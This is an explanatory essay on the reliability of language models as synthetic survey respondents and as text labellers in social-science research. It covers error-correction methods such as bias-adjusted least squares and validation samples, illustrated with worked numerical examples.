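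The draft's claim that LLMs do especially badly on rare groups has weaker support. Its detailed figures, which are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, show a slightly smaller average error for Black Republicans than for white Republicans, so party seems to matter more than rarity.

The narrow range of answers has persisted too. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Most of the researchers work at Artificial Societies, a synthetic-research company, so they had little incentive to exaggerate the failures. On a European survey, every model left unused some answer options that people choose. People used all eleven points of one immigration scale, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10.

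Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, offer a good explanation of why averages can be right when the spread is wrong. They built personas from 14,000 European respondents and compared the respondents' answers to 15 questions with language models' answers. A person's answer depends only partly on characteristics that a persona can list. The listed characteristics accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers. On the same scale, they produced 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5 mini's answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

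The models gave roughly the typical answer for each kind of person and left out most individual differences. Those differences cancel out in a large average, so omitting them does little harm there. Repeated runs added only 12% as much variation as individual differences add to people's answers, so collecting 30 answers per persona, as Bisbee's team did, wouldn't restore what is missing.

Relationships between characteristics and opinions also remain distorted. Personal values supplied about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers, but more than half in Gemini's and about 70% in GPT-5 mini's. In one test by Chidichimo and colleagues, the correlation between skill with numbers and the answer to a question about risky choices was 0.28 among people and 0.11 in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. These studies used different questions and methods from Bisbee's, so they can't show whether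 the share of wrong coefficients has changed from 48%.

Sensitivity to the prompt has changed more. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people in 100 different orders, and estimated support for one abortion restriction ranged from 21% to 41%. In the 2026 benchmark, eight of the nine models gave identical answers whenever the researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning. People did so about 85% of the time, so these models are now too consistent. The order of the answer options and the way researchers describe a respondent still affect some models' answers. Llama 4 Scout, for example, predicted people's answers better from a structured summary of their self-descriptions than from the original text.

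The newer studies mostly compare different models instead of rerunning one over several months, so they don't show how much today's closed models drift. The company still decides when to change or withdraw a model, and researchers can't save a copy of it along with its answers.

Even the favorable result on averages depends on the question. In Chile, González-Bustamante and colleagues found that several models matched more than 90% of people's answers on some questions about trust in institutions, but did much worse on others. In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) had five leading models simulate a survey of 420 Silicon Valley developers about ethics at work, a subject with little published data. The models got the developers' demographics and party balance roughly right. But 74% of the real developers said they would build a feature that restricts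 people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with roughly 30% of the synthetic ones.

The models' answers were also closer to one another than to the developers' answers, so agreement among several LLMs is poor evidence that they are right. Miklian and colleagues suggest running a synthetic survey before the real one to record what conventional wisdom predicts.

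## Correcting errors in text labelled by language models

An LLM's label for a document is easier to check than its imitation of a voter, because a person can read the document and see whether the label is right. A researcher might have an LLM label thousands of party manifestos as populist or not, then use those labels in a regression to see whether populist parties win more votes. The model will mislabel some manifestos, and a newer one will usually mislabel fewer. But companies keep replacing their models, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2023, which can make a study impossible to repeat.

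Bisbee and Spirling (2025) concluded in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, a talk that Bisbee gave online, that researchers can usually make do with a weaker model that they can keep. In the talk's abstract for the University of Michigan's *7th Annual Likert Symposium* (2025), they wrote that refusing open models because they aren't the best available is "likely wrong once their advantages are properly considered". Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) went further in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, arguing that closed models are, with some exceptions, ill-suited to science because companies restrict information about how they build and run them.

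No published paper seems to have followed the talk, so the evidence for the pair's claims is limited to the talk's 33 slides. On the slides, they also described an R software package that would let others apply the correction as "forthcoming".

### Why wrong labels shrink an effect

A model's false-positive rate, a0, is the share of truly inoffensive posts that it labels offensive. Its false-negative rate, a1, is the share of truly offensive posts that it labels inoffensive.

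In an invented example, people share offensive posts 10 more times on average than inoffensive ones. A researcher has 1,000 posts, half of them offensive, and the model mislabels 20% of each kind, so a0 and a1 are both 0.2. It labels 500 posts offensive, of which 400 really are, and it labels the other 500 inoffensive, although 100 of them are offensive. The researcher is therefore comparing a group that is 80% offensive with one that is 20% offensive. The gap between them is 60 percentage points instead of 100, so the difference in shares is 6 instead of 10, and 60% of the true effect remains. In general:

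estimated effect = true effect × (share truly offensive among posts labelled offensive − share truly offensive among posts labelled inoffensive)

The loss also depends on how common each category is and on which kind of mistake the model makes more often. In a real dataset that Bisbee and Spirling used, human coders judged 27.9% of posts offensive, and one model had an a0 of 0.15 and an a1 of 0.42. For every 1,000 posts, that gives roughly:

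| | Labelled offensive | Labelled inoffensive |
|---|---|---|
| Truly offensive | 162 | 117 |
| Truly inoffensive | 108 | 613 |

About 60% of the posts labelled offensive are actually offensive (162 of 270), compared with 16% of the others (117 of 730), so about 44% of the true effect remains. The model's overall error rate, 22.5%, is only slightly higher than in the first example. If the model had mislabelled 20% of each kind of post here too, about 52% of the effect would remain, so the rarity of offensive posts explains only part of the extra loss. The rest occurs because the model's error rate is higher for offensive posts, 42% of which it misses.

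Both calculations assume that the errors are unrelated to how often people share a post, and that the regression includes no other variables. If it does include others, the errors can bias their estimated effects too. For example, if offensive posts come mostly from new accounts and the regression includes account age, the estimated effect of age will include part of the effect of offensiveness.

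### Dividing the error back out

Bisbee and Spirling's remedy is bias-adjusted least squares (BALS), which they took from a 2021 article by the economist Pierre Nguimkeu and colleagues. With no other variables, the correction divides the estimate by the fraction of the effect that remains. For example, dividing an estimate of 4.4 shares by 0.44 recovers the true effect of 10 shares. BALS can also account for other variables correlated with the label.

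To calculate the 0.44, the researcher needs a0 and a1, and finding those requires a gold-standard sample, a subset of posts labelled with enough care to treat as correct. The true share of offensive posts then follows from the share that the model labelled offensive:

true share = (labelled share − a0) ÷ (1 − a0 − a1)

In the example, (0.27 − 0.15) ÷ 0.43 is about 0.28, the correct value. But small mistakes in the error rates matter. A gold-standard sample of 200 posts would contain about 144 inoffensive ones, few enough that the estimate of a0 could be 0.20 by chance. If it were, and a1 were unchanged, the corrected effect would be about 15 shares instead of 10.

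A larger sample fixes that problem, but it doesn't help if the errors are related to the outcome. Suppose 50 Democratic senators devote an average of 26% of their tweets to COVID-19 and 50 Republicans devote 20%, a true gap of 6 points. The model labels every Democrat correctly but mistakes 10 Republicans for Democrats because they write about the virus in 24% of their tweets, almost as often as Democrats do. The 40 remaining Republicans average 19%, and the 60 senators labelled Democratic average 25.7%, so the errors widen the measured gap to 6.7 points. BALS adjusts estimates on the assumption that errors shrink effects, so it would raise this one further, to 8 points.

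In simulations, BALS removed most of the bias when its assumptions held. Bisbee and Spirling described it as moderately sensitive to "reasonable(?)" violations of those assumptions (question mark in original).

### Politicians' tweets and offensive posts

The first of the pair's two case studies repeated a task from Petter Törnberg, who in 2024 had an LLM guess politicians' parties from their tweets. Bisbee and Spirling tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, in 11 countries, and had each model choose between the two dominant parties. Party membership is public, so the correct labels were easy to get. The models had similar error rates, and BALS corrected the bias for all of them.

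However, the pair had designed the outcome in that test to be unrelated to the models' errors. The result confirms that the method works when its main assumption is true, but a researcher with real data needs to know whether it is. The slides' appendix comes closer to addressing this, with a regression of the share of US senators' 2020 tweets that were about COVID-19 on their party. One breakdown puts 11 of 90 senators in the wrong party. Bisbee and Spirling acknowledged that errors can be related to outcomes like this one, and they advised paying attention to the specific application.

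The second case study used social media posts that Steve Rathje and colleagues had given to GPT models to rate for offensiveness. Three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar overall error rates of 20 to 23%. They wrongly flagged only 14 to 15% of inoffensive posts but missed 34 to 42% of offensive ones. Bisbee and Spirling list equal error rates for the two categories as an assumption of BALS, and these rates are far from equal. They simulated an outcome with the same error rates and warned that the correction might fail or inflate the estimate under such conditions. The simple division above works with unequal rates as long as the researcher knows them, so the reason for the inflation isn't obvious, and the slides don't explain it.

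Both case studies use only closed OpenAI models. The pair therefore extrapolate from older and smaller closed models when they conclude that accuracy is a poor reason to avoid open ones. This is plausible, since the formula depends only on the error rates and not on who made the model, but they didn't test it directly.

### How often errors change the conclusion

Bisbee and Spirling told their audience that misclassification is "rarely going to overturn conclusions", but Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Hacking* that it often does. They had 18 LLMs relabel texts from 37 human-labelled tasks in published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both sets of labels and compared which effects were statistically significant. Labels from leading models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from small models did so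 for half. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as overturning a conclusion. Suppose that with correct labels an effect is 2.5 times its standard error, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If labelling errors reduce the effect to 60% of its size, the ratio falls to about 1.5 and the effect is no longer significant. Baumann's team would count that as a wrong conclusion, while Bisbee and Spirling might call it moderate attenuation, their term for an effect that has shrunk somewhat. Most of the wrong conclusions in Baumann's study were missed effects, and wrong conclusions were most common for results near the significance threshold.

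BALS can't make those results statistically significant, because dividing by 0.6 enlarges the standard error along with the estimate and leaves their ratio at 1.5. Only more data can raise the ratio. Offsetting the loss takes roughly 2.8 times as many documents when 60% of the effect remains, and five times as many when 44% does. An LLM can label extra posts cheaply when there are millions to choose from, but a study that compares senators is limited to 100 of them.

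The false positives are harder to reconcile with the slides. If errors were unrelated to everything else in the regression, they would shrink real effects, but false positives would stay near the usual 5%. Baumann's team got false positives 30 to 40% of the time when it combined human and LLM labels without a correction, so the errors must often have been related to the variables under study. BALS assumes they are not. In the team's main example, the label is the outcome, such as whether a manifesto takes a right-wing position, whereas Bisbee and Spirling use labels as explanatory variables. But errors related to other variables cause problems in both settings.

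The evidence is similar when the labels are used as explanatory variables. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models score the same work tasks for their exposure to AI, then used the scores to estimate economic effects. Depending on the model, the estimates for individuals differed by a factor of 2.4, and those for counties went from significantly negative to positive but insignificant. With this much disagreement among the best models, using one of them does not ensure a reliable estimate.

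Errors in ordinary survey data can also reverse a conclusion. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (Denteh and Nguimkeu, 2025), co-written by one of the economists behind BALS, studies people in Ghana who misreported whether they had health insurance. In the uncorrected data, more education was associated with higher enrollment, but under both of the corrections the authors favored, it was associated with lower enrollment. They also quote a 2017 review, which found that a correction that wrongly assumes random errors "can make estimates substantively worse".

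"Rarely" is therefore too strong. A mediocre model will probably still detect a large effect in a large dataset, but even a good model may miss a borderline one. Bisbee and Spirling's claim that checks and corrections matter more than the choice of model is better supported. In Baumann's analysis, the nature of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variation in risk, and model performance for only 8%.

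Baumann's team also found that a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. This finding supports using reproducible models, for a reason the slides don't give. If the model is open, a skeptic can rerun the labelling with other prompts and check whether the result holds.

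### Getting more from the gold-standard sample

BALS uses the gold-standard sample only to estimate a few numbers, mainly the two error rates. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, use such a sample, which they call a validation sample, to measure the bias in the regression itself. Suppose that, by the LLM's labels, Conservative manifestos are 12 points more likely than Labour ones to be right-wing. In a random sample that experts have also read, the gap is 10 points by the LLM's labels and 15 by the experts'. The LLM's gap is 5 points too small in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 17. This works even if the model makes more mistakes on one party's manifestos, because the sample includes those mistakes.

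The three economists agree with Bisbee and Spirling that a study needs careful labels for at least some documents, but they are stricter about studies that have none. In an earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models* (2024), their advice to researchers who can't collect validation data and model the errors was "don't".

This approach makes estimates noisier, because a few hundred documents measure the bias imprecisely. Baumann's team found that similar corrections reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Just 100 human labels, with no LLM labels, often gave the best protection against false positives. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports more favorable results for combining human and LLM labels. In tests on four datasets, two corrections came closer on average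 to the reference results than a small set of expert labels did, although the better of the two was also less consistent. Both findings can be true, because an estimate can be closer to the truth on average and still be too uncertain to count as significant.

A researcher who uses the labels as explanatory variables can also model how the errors depend on the outcome. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reports a simulation in which that model left something out. The corrected coefficient on the label came close to the truth, but the coefficient on another variable was still clearly biased.

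All these methods treat the gold-standard labels as correct. Bisbee and Spirling suggest producing them by hand or with a cutting-edge LLM, but the second option is risky. If the weak model and the strong one both miss sarcasm, their shared mistakes will count as correct labels, and a1 will be too low. Human labels can also be wrong, particularly for subjective qualities such as offensiveness.

A bad definition can also bias estimates. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) discuss a political scientist who wants to know whether exposure to protests reduces the vote for the party in power. The researcher gives the LLM a codebook, the written rules for what counts as a protest. If the rules leave out strikes, a more accurate model will leave them out more reliably. Halterman and Keith's simulations showed that with an incomplete codebook, greater accuracy made the estimates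 less variable but didn't remove the bias. BALS wouldn't remove it either if the people labelling the gold-standard sample used the same codebook, because the correction would only bring the estimate closer to what those rules produce.

Even with a good definition, BALS estimates a single corrected effect for everyone, which may hide differences that matter. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses LinkedIn job postings as an example. Remote work raised pay by about 15% for jobs that were already remote but would raise it by about 23% for on-site jobs. An ordinary regression produces neither figure, so a researcher has to decide which jobs the question is about before correcting the labels.
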